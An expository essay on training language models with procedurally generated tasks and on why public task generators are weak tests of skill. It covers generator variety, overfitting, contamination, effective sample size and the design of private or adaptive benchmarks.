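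Zeng and colleagues studied the effect of variety more directly with their 400 generators. They set aside 50 at random and used 50 problems from each as a test. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the remaining generators, keeping the rest of the training the same. Every model did better on the test as the number of training generators increased.

The improvement can't come from more data, because even a single generator can produce unlimited problems. The statistical argument about unseen templates also applies to unseen generators, and it fits unusually well here because the training and held-out generators were chosen at random from the same 400. The argument doesn't cover problems from outside that set, and some of the improvement could come from wording or answer formats that the whole set shares.

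Each generator starts at level 0 and adds harder levels as the model succeeds. Once the window of practice levels is full, each new level replaces the easiest one. With a window of four levels, for instance, a model that has reached level 7 practises on levels 4 to 7.

Fixed difficulty worked less well. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model to sort lists at levels 0 and 1 only, it eventually solved every problem and had nothing more to learn. With levels 0 to 100, most problems were unsuitable. A better fixed range would have to be found separately for each generator, because after 400 training steps on 256 generators, the hardest level that a model had reached varied from 0 to 12.

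For their main result, Zeng and colleagues used all 400 generators to train ProRL-1.5B-v2, which had already had more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RLVR on about 136,000 problems and had stopped improving much. About 1,100 extra GPU-hours on the generators raised its average score on six outside benchmarks in maths, programming and logic by 3.37 points, compared with 0.49 points from 3,600 extra GPU-hours on its old problems.

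The model had stopped learning from the old problems, so they are a weak comparison, and any new problems might have helped. But in a separate experiment with a model that had never had this kind of training, the generated tasks also led to scores about 2 points higher than DeepMath-103K did. Four of the six benchmarks test maths, which could have favoured DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult maths problems.

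### Puzzles and pictures

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *SynLogic*, wrote 35 logic tasks, including Sudoku, ciphers and the game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They trained two base models, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. They trained the smaller one, with 7 billion parameters, on only 27 of the tasks because it made no progress on the other eight.

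The model's accuracy on new puzzles from the practised tasks rose from 2.8% to 44.4%. This training included no maths problems, but the model also improved from 64.6% to 71.8% on MATH 500, a selection from MATH, from 30% to 55% on the AMC 2023 competition, and from 0.3% to 10% on AIME 2024.

These gains look larger because they are measured against a base model. Qwen's own instruction-following version of the same model scored 76.4%, 52.5% and 6.3% on the three maths tests, so the model trained on puzzles beat it on two and lost on one. On average, the puzzle-trained model gained 14 points over the base model but only half a point over the instruction-following one. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 13.7 and 3.1 points. Neither comparison is ideal, because the base model was unprepared for any kind of test and the instruction-following model had received much more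 training of other kinds.

SynLogic's results on logic benchmarks are less independent of its training data. Liu and colleagues took some of their training tasks from BBH and BBEH, two collections of difficult reasoning tasks, and also used both collections as tests. They checked that no training question was identical to a test question, but training and test questions could still come from the same tasks. Despite this overlap, the smaller model scored 8.0% on BBEH, below the instruction-following model's 12.4%.

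In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model on a mix of the puzzles and maths problems. It did about as well at maths as a model trained on maths alone for the same number of steps, although it had seen fewer maths problems. Either the puzzles partly made up for the missing maths problems, or those problems would have added little.

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) used Enigmata, a similar collection from 2025 with 36 families of puzzles, and had to correct several faults in it. In two families, the checker accepted only the solution stored by the program that generated the puzzle, even when others were valid. A model trained on such puzzles can improve its score only by learning which solution the program tends to store. The paper also removed the crosswords, which a program had assembled from a pool of clues with made-up letters as filler.

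Enigmata and SynLogic both include Sudoku and the game of 24, so a researcher could measure the generator gap directly by training a model on one library's Sudokus and testing it on equally hard ones from the other. *SAT-RL* (2026) lists 1,901 puzzles in Enigmata's test set, with 60 in most families, so a test would be easy to assemble.

Some developers rely on broad task generators to prevent overfitting but have not measured whether this works. *Reasoning Core* (2026), for example, describes generators that draw on the whole of first-order logic and on randomly created planning problems. It reports no RLVR experiments and states that transfer to less formal subjects, such as legal reasoning, is untested.

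The largest collection, from *TRON* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), has 520 generators that each draw an image and ask a question about it. One draws a triangle with two angles marked and asks for the third, which takes four chained deductions at the hardest level. Training on the whole collection raised three models' average scores on ten outside benchmarks by 2.5 to 3.1 points.

They also trained a separate copy of one model on each of five groups of generators. The results suggest that the number of generators matters less than what they contain. Training on the 30 counting generators raised the average score on the outside benchmarks by 1.4 points, while training on the 104 generators for patterns and logic raised it by less than 0.2. Training on all 520 raised it by 2.6. On PuzzleVQA, a benchmark of visual patterns, each of the five specialised models did worse than the original, and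 only the model trained on all 520 generators did better.

Yang and colleagues argue that skills transfer between tasks that look different but need similar reasoning. In their most striking example, practice on mathematical pictures improved a model's score on mazes by 20 points, while practice on spatial tasks improved it by 16.7. But the maze scores move in steps of about 3.3 points, as they would on a test of 30 mazes, so the difference between the two models is probably a single maze. The examples were also selected from favourable results across many parts of the benchmarks, so the averages are safer to rely on.

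### Comparing the gains

The next table lists these results together. Gains are in percentage points, and a dash means the main results don't include accuracy on practised tasks. The independent test is OpenToM for the first two rows and the average of the three maths tests for SynLogic.

| Study | Practice | Model | Gain on the generator's own tasks | Gain on independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
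| Sarangi and Salam | HiToM | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.5 | 0.7 |
| Sarangi and Salam | HiToM, FANToM and ExploreToM | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.8 | 0.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | SynLogic, 27 tasks | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 41.6 | 14.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | SynLogic, 35 tasks | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 51.3 | 13.7 |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Reasoning Gym, maths | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | – | 0.5 (GSM8K), 9.7 (MATH) |
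| Stojanovski and colleagues | Reasoning Gym, maths | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | – | 0.5 (GSM8K), 1.1 (MATH) |
| Zeng and colleagues | RLVE, 400 generators | ProRL-1.5B-v2 | – | 3.4 (six benchmarks) |
| Yang and colleagues | TRON, 520 generators | three vision models | – | 2.5 to 3.1 (ten benchmarks) |

Where both figures exist, the gain on practised tasks is much larger. This doesn't by itself mean that the models overfitted. People who practise Sudoku improve more at Sudoku than at algebra, and that doesn't mean they learned Sudoku badly. The difference between SynLogic's two gains isn't a generator gap, because its puzzles and the maths tests require different skills. OpenToM tests something much closer to the skill that HiToM was supposed to teach, so the lack of improvement there is more worrying.

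Models trained on the broad collections did better on independent tasks than models trained on the theory-of-mind datasets, which fits the idea that variety helps. But the studies also differ in their models, subjects and amount of training, so the table alone can't establish this. Zeng and colleagues' comparison of 1, 4, 16 and 256 generators is stronger evidence because only the number of generators changed.

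All the models in the table are small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters. Larger models might gain less from training on generated tasks, or they might generalize better from it.

### What the models may have learned

A model that improves on independent tasks may have learned only to present its answers properly, not to reason better. This is most plausible for SynLogic's base models, which got no reward unless they put their reasoning and answer inside the right markers. It may also explain much of the improvement across categories in Reasoning Gym. To measure the effect, a developer could train a second copy of the model with a reward for the format alone and see how much of the gain it reproduced.

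Another possibility is that the model learned to reason for longer. During training, SynLogic's models gave increasingly long answers and used phrases such as "check again" more often. Checking its work helps a model in maths, but a model can learn this habit without learning anything about logic, and many other kinds of practice might have taught it too. Longer reasoning also doesn't guarantee success, since the model in Pang and Wang's experiment often failed by guessing at great length.

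RLVR might also draw out abilities that a model already had. Researchers disagree about this. Pang and Wang cite evidence that models learn to combine skills in new ways, but also arguments that training mostly makes existing behaviour more frequent. The Reasoning Gym experiment fits the second view, because Llama had more practice than Qwen on the same tasks but gained far less on MATH. Much of Qwen's improvement must therefore depend on what it had learned earlier.

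A model that scores near zero before training may already be able to solve some of the problems. If it solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, it will usually fail when tested once, but 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success. Training could then make that success routine without teaching the model anything new. Testers can check for this by letting the untrained model try each problem many times.

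Zeng and colleagues' experiment with ProRL-1.5B-v2 is the hardest to explain unless the model learned something new. The model's earlier training had already given it every opportunity to learn the answer format, reason at length and make the most of its existing abilities, and more of the same training had almost stopped helping. After training on generated tasks, it improved on six benchmarks that the generators weren't designed to resemble, although the average gain was a modest 3.4 points.

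If the generated tasks only draw out abilities the model already has, a developer may still be satisfied with the result. But once the model has learned to use the right format or check its work reliably, adding more generators will bring little further improvement.

### Practice before ordinary text

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, avoided most of these complications by starting with untrained networks, which had no abilities to draw out. (This is a different Jiang from the one who studied training levels in Procgen.) The team trained the networks first on meaningless sequences from simple programs, then on ordinary text, code or maths. In one kind of sequence, every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. In another, the network sees a list such as 4 7 4 2 7 and must repeat it without duplicates (4 7 2).

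The team used small two-layer networks to test particular skills. In one task, the network sees 30 pairs of symbols and has to recall which symbol goes with a given marker. Its accuracy was about 10% without the early practice and 98% after practice on brackets. For each skill, the team then took the kind of practice that had worked best and shuffled the symbols within each sequence, and the benefit disappeared. So the networks had learned something from the structure of the sequences, and extra training steps or mere exposure to the symbols can't explain the improvement.

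Larger networks, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, also benefited. In one experiment, networks trained on 2.1 million generated tokens (a token is a word or part of one) before 655 million tokens of web text. After training on the generated tokens, a network could reach the usual level of performance with only 55% of the web text. The figures were 67% for code and 86% for maths. Using more generated tokens wasn't always better. The shuffling experiment used only the two-layer networks, so it doesn't directly show why the larger ones improved.

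These programs are at least as simple as the generators that Chollet distrusts, and anyone could reverse-engineer them. A network can evidently learn something useful from such a program even though the program's tasks are worthless as a measure of ability.

But the same practice made some skills worse. The next table shows its effect on removing duplicates. In a language model, attention layers gather information from other parts of the text, and the layers between them, called MLP layers, process it at each position. For the last row, Jiang and colleagues kept only the practised attention layers and reset the rest of the network before training it on the new task.

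| What the network kept from practice | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no practice) | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Everything | 18.9% | 53.4% | 44.6% | 93.5% |
| Attention layers only | 88.9% | 81.1% | 54.4% | 98.1% |

The whole practised network was hardly better at recall than an unpractised one, but using only its attention layers raised recall to 89%. The attention layers had apparently learned a way of finding symbols that helps with many tasks, while the rest of the network had learned something that suited the practice sequences but hurt performance on other tasks. One training run can therefore produce both a transferable skill and overfitting to the generator, in different parts of the network. Both versions were worse than an unpractised network at reversed addition, in which the digits appear in reverse order.

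The small amount of generated data may have helped the larger networks so much partly because it came first. The networks then trained on hundreds of times as much ordinary text, which could correct any habits that suited only the generated sequences. In RLVR, the generated tasks usually come near the end of training, so there may be little later training to correct such habits. This explanation is a guess, but a developer could test it by training two copies of a model on the same generated tasks, one copy before its ordinary training and the other after it.

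## Testing with generators that models may have trained on

Many of the libraries that developers use to train models would also be convenient for testing them. Reasoning Gym, for example, can generate as many questions with verifiable answers as a tester needs, but the tester can't easily find out which models were trained on it.

The argument against using a public generator as a test has three premises:

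1. Anyone can run the generator, so a developer can give a model unlimited practice on it.
2. Practice can raise a model's score without teaching it the target skill, as happened with BERT on SimpleLogic.
3. A new seed gives a new instance from the same program, so the higher score carries over to fresh instances.

If all three are true, a high score on fresh instances is weak evidence of the skill. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model with the skill has a 90% chance of a high score and a model without it has a 5% chance. If we initially think a model is equally likely to have or lack the skill, a high score should make us about 95% confident that the model has it. If practice raises the 5% chance to 60%, the same score should make us only 60% confident. The model may well have the skill, but we need other evidence to tell.

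### Practice that raised only one score

Nguyen and Trinh (2026) give an unusually clear example of the second and third premises in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*. Working on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the ARC puzzles, they took a small model built by the winners of the 2025 competition and trained it on 36,000 puzzles from a generator with 72 short programs, along with 1,090 real puzzles. They then tested it on new puzzles from the same 72 programs and on real puzzles.

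| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New puzzles from the same programs | 14 of 240 (5.8%) | 148 of 240 (61.7%) |
| Real ARC-AGI-2 test inputs | 9 of 47 (19.1%) | 8 of 47 (17.0%) |

The first row alone would overstate how much the model improved at this sort of puzzle. Difficulty doesn't explain the lack of a similar gain in the second row, because the model did better on the real puzzles than on the generated ones before it practised. The test had only 47 inputs, so it could have missed an improvement of several points. But the trained model also did slightly worse than the original on ARC's hidden tasks, though only by about as much as scores vary between runs.

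All 240 generated puzzles came from programs the model had practised on. The model may have learned each of the 72 programs separately, or it may have learned something that would help with a new program by the same authors but nowhere else. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, so it can't separate the template gap from the generator gap.

### If the practice teaches the skill

A defender of public generators could reply that practice on a broad enough generator teaches the skill itself, and that pupils may fairly prepare for an arithmetic exam by doing arithmetic. Zeng and colleagues' result with 400 generators supports this reply, since their model improved on benchmarks they had not written. The competition winners' result gives it some support too. They trained their model on 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic, and it did better on hidden, human-made puzzles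 than any other entry.

This is a good argument for training on generators, but not for testing with them. A model will score well on a generator it has practised on whether or not the generator was broad enough to teach the skill. The tester needs questions from another source to find out whether the model learned the skill.

A generator's breadth is also hard to judge by inspection. Nguyen and Trinh wrote a second generator with 12,000 rules. They admitted a rule only if it behaved differently from the others on a fixed set of test grids, and they rejected any puzzle that one of 12 simple shortcuts could solve, such as copying or cropping the input. They then trained a model on real puzzles and 95,993 generated ones. It scored 28.6% in its one run on the hidden tasks, while a model trained further on real puzzles alone averaged 31.7% over 22 runs.

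A single run can't show that the generated puzzles did harm, and the starting model had already been trained on so many synthetic puzzles that it may have had little left to learn from more. But the new generator's puzzles also had recurring features, despite its 12,000 rules. Every input had six colours and a strip at the border that showed what each colour was for. The output was smaller than the input in 84% of the examples, compared with 23% in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles.

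### Arithmetic that no model had seen

A new generator can be an excellent test before models have trained on it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used one to investigate why reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5 models on maths benchmarks even when the rewards were random or wrong. Other researchers had reported this result and found that the same training did little for Llama models.

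Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had trained on MATH-500, a selection of competition problems, so they gave it the first 60% of each problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Another Qwen model was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It supplied the rest of the question, about 2²⁴ being a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. On a benchmark released after the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed no problems exactly.

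This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen the problems, but it doesn't prove that memory caused the improvement under random rewards, because random rewards might also help a model that is simply good at maths. To separate these explanations, the team wrote RandomCalculation, a generator that combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into calculations of 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen on 700 problems of a given length and kept 300 for validation.

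The answers often have many decimal places, so a reward for exact answers would almost never be paid. If a is the model's answer and b the correct one, the reward is approximately

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

The correct answer to one problem is 8586.000365. A model that answered 8586 would earn a reward of 0.9998, and one that answered 8580 would still earn about 0.5, so the reward can rise because a model makes better estimates or because it finds more exact solutions.

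With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random and wrong rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains came mainly from contamination.

Contamination probably explains much of the effect, but the new test changes the skill being tested as well as removing the contamination. A random reward might have made Qwen more likely to use some habit that helps with competition problems but not with ten steps of awkward arithmetic. The team that reported the original effect thought reasoning in code was such a habit. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would have been a closer comparison. Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from adapting to the prompt format, since the untrained model did much better without the standard chat format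 than with it.

The generator gave an uncontaminated test because it was newer than the models. Its code is now public, so a future model could train on its problems. The validation problems came from the same generator as the training problems. Qwen's results on them therefore show that it learned to handle new instances, but not whether it would do better on calculations written by another author.

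### What ARC Prize claims about practice

ARC is a harder case because outsiders don't know what the leading models trained on. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o3 had trained on the public training tasks of ARC's first version when it scored 75.7% on the semi-private ones. Semi-private tasks are unpublished, but testers send them to companies' models over the internet. Training on the public tasks was legitimate, since ARC Prize publishes them so that systems can learn the format and basic concepts.

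A year later, ARC Prize (2025) warned that a model could overfit to the benchmark without seeing any private tasks if those tasks were too similar to the public ones and the model had trained on enough public data of that kind. ARC Prize believed this was happening but wasn't sure whether it was intentional or how much it raised scores. Chollet and colleagues repeated both reservations in their technical report. Neither they nor ARC Prize claimed that AI companies had trained on generated tasks that resemble the benchmark's.

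*ARC-AGI-3* raised that possibility in 2026 and explained how it could work. A developer could ask a model to invent puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat this until there are millions of puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation says only that leading models' practice puzzles were "possibly" generated for the purpose, and the colour-code evidence described earlier can't show whether they were. Nobody has published an estimate of how much lower the scores would have been without this practice.

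ARC Prize's rule of thumb, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), is that a system that hasn't overfitted should have comparable scores on matched public and private sets. A large difference would be a reason to suspect overfitting, but it can have other causes. In that project, data-retention rules forced the developer to use a weaker version of the system on the semi-private tasks, which lowered its accuracy. Similar scores are less informative, because a model that had overfitted to something the two sets share should also score similarly on both.

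When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model scored 0.5% on its semi-private games, which are deliberately unlike the public ones. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard test program and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Memorising the public games can't easily explain these scores. ARC Prize calls them meaningful progress towards generalization, but not proof of general intelligence, and doesn't discuss whether Astra had been trained on similar games.

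Scores on the public games deserve more caution. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on them from models released after the games. The researchers hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but a model could still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves, so they claim only to have saturated the public set.

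### Designing a better test

A developer who controls training should set aside some instances, some templates and some whole generators before it starts. Instances are easy to separate by seed, but templates need more care because they can reappear under another name. Nguyen and Trinh held out 600 of their 12,000 rules, and 457 of these later reappeared in a training set derived from the corpus. None of the example grids reappeared, so a search for duplicate questions would have missed the problem.

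Comparing what the rules do is safer. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark with a private set of new puzzle rules, ran existing solvers for 400 public ARC tasks on the new rules, and none worked. It then ran the new rules' solvers on all 1,920 public tasks and dropped six rules that matched at least one task.

Testing on one held-out generator isn't enough, because the result may not hold for another. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to write "harnesses", extra instructions and tools that help a model play, using three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. *ARC-AGI-3* takes such results as evidence that harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games used to write the harnesses, so this harness apparently did carry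 over to one new game and not to the other.

The most useful addition is a second generator for the same skill, written by someone who hasn't seen the first. For the toy problem, that person might get a short description ("word problems about totals that take up to four additions or subtractions") and the required answer format, but no templates. If both generators are available for training, the developer can train one copy of the model on each and test both copies on both. If the second generator is just harder, both copies will do worse on it. If each copy does best on the generator it was trained on, as the two BERTs did with the SimpleLogic samplers, difficulty can't fully explain the results.

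The two generators should still be about equally hard. *Continual-ARC* matched its private rules to public tasks partly by testing GPT-6 Luna, which at first scored 3.7 to 5.6 points higher on the new rules. This check is reasonable, but it could go wrong if the model used to compare difficulty has trained on the public tasks. Those tasks would then look easier than they are, and the tester would choose private tasks that are too easy, hiding some of the gap in scores that the private set is meant to reveal. People who have never seen either set would be better judges of difficulty.

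The tester can also use values outside the practised range, which would expose the model that tests for primes by dividing only by 2, 3, 5 and 7. Another option is to break a suspected cue without changing the answer. For example, Maria's problem could start with her new total of 252 toys, including a new tube of bouncy balls, and then list her 47 building blocks, 22 stuffed animals and 63 stacking rings. The answer is still 120, but a model that subtracts the first three numbers from the fourth will output −258, which is very unlikely to come from any other mistake.

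Harder questions should normally stay harder after training. Sarangi and Salam's model did better on fourth-order questions about beliefs than on first-order ones, which hinted that it had found a shortcut. Comparing scores this way doesn't help once a model gets nearly everything right. It also assumes that a model that hasn't trained on the task does worse on the harder questions, which is worth confirming.

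All these tests are more informative if the developer runs them before and after training. In the earlier invented example, a model scored 90% on unseen templates and 62% on a teacher's problems, a gap of 28 points. Suppose it had scored 70% and 58% before training. The gap would have grown from 12 points to 28, so training would have added 16. But if it had started at 88% and 60%, the gap would already have been 28 points, and training on the generator would not have caused it.

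Testers usually can't get a version of a finished commercial model from before it was trained on a generator's problems. They can instead write a new generator, or compare models released before and after an old one became public, though newer models tend to be better anyway. Wu and colleagues' completion test could also be adapted to templates. If a model is given the first half of a toy problem with new numbers and continues in the template's exact words, it was probably trained on the template. The tester would still have to find out whether the model had overfitted to it.

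### Interpreting the results

The next table lists the most likely diagnosis for each pattern, together with a rival explanation to rule out.

| Result | Likely diagnosis | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High on practised instances, low on fresh ones from the same templates | The model memorised instances | The new values make the questions harder |
| High on fresh instances, low on unseen templates | It learned methods that fit only the practised templates | The unseen templates are harder |
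| High on unseen templates, low on a second generator | It overfitted to the first generator | The second generator is harder, tests a different skill or expects another answer format |
| Training raises scores on both generators by similar amounts | It learned the skill | It learned the answer format, or both generators share a cue |
| Accuracy falls outside the practised range | Its method works only within that range | Any model would find those values harder |
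| Accuracy falls when a cue changes but the answer doesn't | It relied on the cue | The new wording is less clear |
| Harder questions get higher scores than easier ones | It uses a shortcut that works better on harder questions | The "harder" questions aren't really harder, or it practised mostly on them |
| Low on everything, including practised instances | It learned little | The checker can't read its answers |

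The controls suggested earlier, an unpractised model to measure difficulty and a copy rewarded only for format, can test many of these rival explanations. Neither control helps if the two generators share a cue. Researchers then have to think of the cue and test for it, or add a third generator that is unlikely to have it.

Test conditions also have to be identical. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning effort set to "low", scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 with one test program and 98.0% with the other. That difference is larger than most studies of overfitting have found. The set of tasks a model solves can also change between runs even when the total barely does. *PotARCin* found that GPT-5.4 passed 185 tasks in one run and 188 in the next, but only 146 in both. A developer who compares which tasks a model solves before and after training should therefore run each test several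 times.

### How many questions a template is worth

Testers who use templates often overestimate how precise their results are. GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 questions, but a model's results on them aren't independent, because a model that can solve one version of the bouncy-ball problem can probably solve many of the other 49.

Let n be the number of questions and m the number from each template. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let σ² be the variance of one score. Let r be the correlation between the scores on two questions from the same template. The total score on one template then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ², because each question is correlated with the m − 1 others. If the n/m templates are independent, the average score on the whole test has variance

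σ²[1 + (m − 1)r] / n

With n independent questions, it would be σ²/n. The test is therefore only as precise as one with this many independent questions:

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For 5,000 questions, with 50 per template and r = 0.5, the effective sample size is 5,000/25.5, or about 196. If a model scores 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 5.6 points. Treating the questions as independent would give a margin of only 1.1 points.

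| Templates | Instances of each | Questions | Effective number if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 196 |
| 100 | no limit | no limit | 200 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 1,667 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

After the first few instances, more of them add almost nothing, and the only way past 200 is to write more templates.

r depends on the model. If the model solves template t with probability p_t, and p is the average of p_t across templates, then r is the variance of p_t divided by p(1 − p). For the model described earlier, which always solves 60 templates and solves the other 40 half the time, p = 0.8 and the variance is 0.06, so r is 0.375 and the effective number is 258.

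Earlier, the shared templates made scores on the 50 GSM-Symbolic sets vary less than independent questions would, but here they make the result less certain. Both are correct because the uncertainty depends on which templates we want to measure performance on. For these particular 100 templates, 5,000 questions are plenty, and with r = 0.5 the margin is only about 0.8 points. The formula applies when the 100 templates stand for all the templates someone might have written, which is usually what people care about. Comparing two models on the same templates is easier because a hard template tends to lower both scores. The reanalysis by Długosz and colleagues used this by giving each template its own difficulty.

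With r = 0.5, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 111 for the 240 puzzles from 72 programs. The margin of error around 61.7% is then about 9 points, which is far too small to explain the rise from 5.8%.

The same reasoning applies to whole generators. If the correlation between problems from one generator is 0.5, the 2,500 problems from Zeng and colleagues' 50 held-out generators give about as much information as 98 independent problems. A single second generator gives at most as much information as two, however many problems it produces. Testing on it can reveal that a model overfitted to the first generator, but it can't give a precise estimate of how well the model would do on generators in general.

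### Private and adaptive generators

Keeping a generator private stops developers from practising on it directly. *Continual-ARC* explains why private seeds alone aren't enough: "A new seed changes the instances and not the rules." Its private set therefore has new rules, and competitors send in their code instead of receiving the tasks. This is harder to arrange with companies that won't hand over their models, so testers often have to send them the questions and risk a leak.

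Private templates still reflect their author's habits, so they may closely resemble published ones. If they do, a developer can train a model on imitations of the published templates and get much of the benefit of training on the private ones. If the two sets are very different, this training helps less, but the sets are also harder to match for difficulty, which makes a lower score on the private set harder to interpret. Outsiders also can't check a private set for wrong answers or ambiguous questions.

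Even a hidden test reveals some information each time it returns a score. Nguyen and Trinh report 189 runs on ARC's semi-private tasks. Among 22 runs of essentially one model, the average score was 31.7% and the best was 34.4%, so a team that published only its best run would have overstated its result by 2.7 percentage points by chance. The paper reports averages as well as best scores. Limiting submissions reduces this problem, as does adding a second private set that a team can use only once.

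An adaptive generator changes its questions in response to the model. If it only raises the difficulty, as the ones in *RLVE* do, it fills the same templates with new values and keeps most of its regularities. The "teacher" that Chollet proposed would have to invent new kinds of task, which would make it much harder to prepare for the test by learning a fixed list of templates. But two models that get different questions don't have directly comparable scores, and somebody has to check that each new task has a clear answer. If a language model writes the tasks, they will probably reflect the kinds of puzzle it tends to produce. A developer with access to the teacher could also train on its tasks, much as in the loop that *ARC-AGI-3* describes.

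A tester could instead write a new generator for each round of testing and publish it afterwards. Others could then check its questions, and any training on it would come too late to affect that round's scores. *PotARCin* comes close to this with 50 new handmade ARC-style tasks, each with its own generator and checker. The tasks are already public, so they are most useful for testing models that finished training before September 2026.
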